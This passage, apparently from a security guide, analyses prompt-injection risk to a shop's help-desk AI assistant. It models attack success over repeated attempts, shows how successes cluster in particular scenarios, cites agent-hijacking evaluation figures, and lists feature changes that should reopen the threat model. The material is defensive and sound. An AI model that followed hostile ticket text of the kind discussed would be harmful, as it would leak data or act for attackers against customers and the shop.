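Suppose tests show that 1% of attacks on the assistant succeed. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of another succeeding, the chance of at least one success is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* is the number of attempts. With *p* at 0.01 and *n* at 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With ten attempts that chance is just under 10%, and with a thousand at least one success is almost certain.

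Attempts on a language model are rarely independent. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US standards agency, reports a test in which five attacks on an older Claude model succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%, when independent attempts at 57% would have brought it to almost 100%. Other tests have shown the same pattern:

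| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Same | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| NIST, five attacks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, with probes | 2.05% | 200 per scenario | About 39 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 |

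The differences arise because successful attacks cluster in particular scenarios. In a test of computer use, five of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, that would happen about once in 38,000 such tests.

Suppose one hostile text in twenty works 20% of the time and the other nineteen never work. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 5% chance of any success, because that text probably never works. An attacker who tries 100 different texts once each has about a 63% chance. Both average one success, but the first attacker usually gets none and occasionally gets about twenty.

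The independence formula can therefore overstate the danger from an attacker who repeats one attack and understate the danger from one who learns. NIST's testers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, raised the success rate from 11% to 81% by developing new attacks for the model they were testing. NIST also reports that a later public competition, with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, produced at least one successful attack on every model.

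Anyone can become a customer of the shop and test attacks on the assistant. An attack that works once will probably work on other customers' tickets too. The shop can at least watch for accounts that send many odd tickets.

For planning, the expected number of successes is often more useful than the chance of at least one. If 10,000 hostile tickets arrive with a 1% success rate, the shop should expect about 100 successes, whether or not they cluster. The harm depends on what each successful attack can reach. NIST notes that a low success rate isn't a reason to ignore an attack that steals a large amount of data, because the consequences are much worse than those of sending a harmless email.

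### Changes that should reopen the threat model

Microsoft's July guidance describes how permissions grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first task only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds broad write access without reconsidering the original role. Microsoft recommends requiring new approval whenever a workflow changes materially. For an AI feature, five kinds of change should count as material even when the code involved is small:

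| Change | Example at the help desk | What the team should check again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data source | The assistant starts reading product reviews | Who can write them, and what else the model can read in the same session |
| New tool | It can book a courier collection | What an attacker could request, and whose permissions the tool uses |
| New memory | It remembers a customer's preferences between tickets | Whether hostile text can survive into later tickets, and who can delete it |
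| New output format | It produces PDF letters | Which programs open the file, and whether they contact other servers |
| New default | Refunds under £20 no longer need approval | Who gets the new setting, and whether an approval step has disappeared |

The first three changes usually need someone to write code or grant access, so a team can make a security review part of that work. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' survey wanted checklists and integration with their existing task tracker. At the shop, any task that adds a tool to the assistant could automatically create a second task to redo the count.

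Changes to output formats and defaults are easier to miss because a supplier can make them. If the help-desk software supplier turns on image previews for all its customers, the shop's Release 1 gains an outbound channel and its count rises from zero to one. Someone at the shop has to read the supplier's release notes and test the display after each update.
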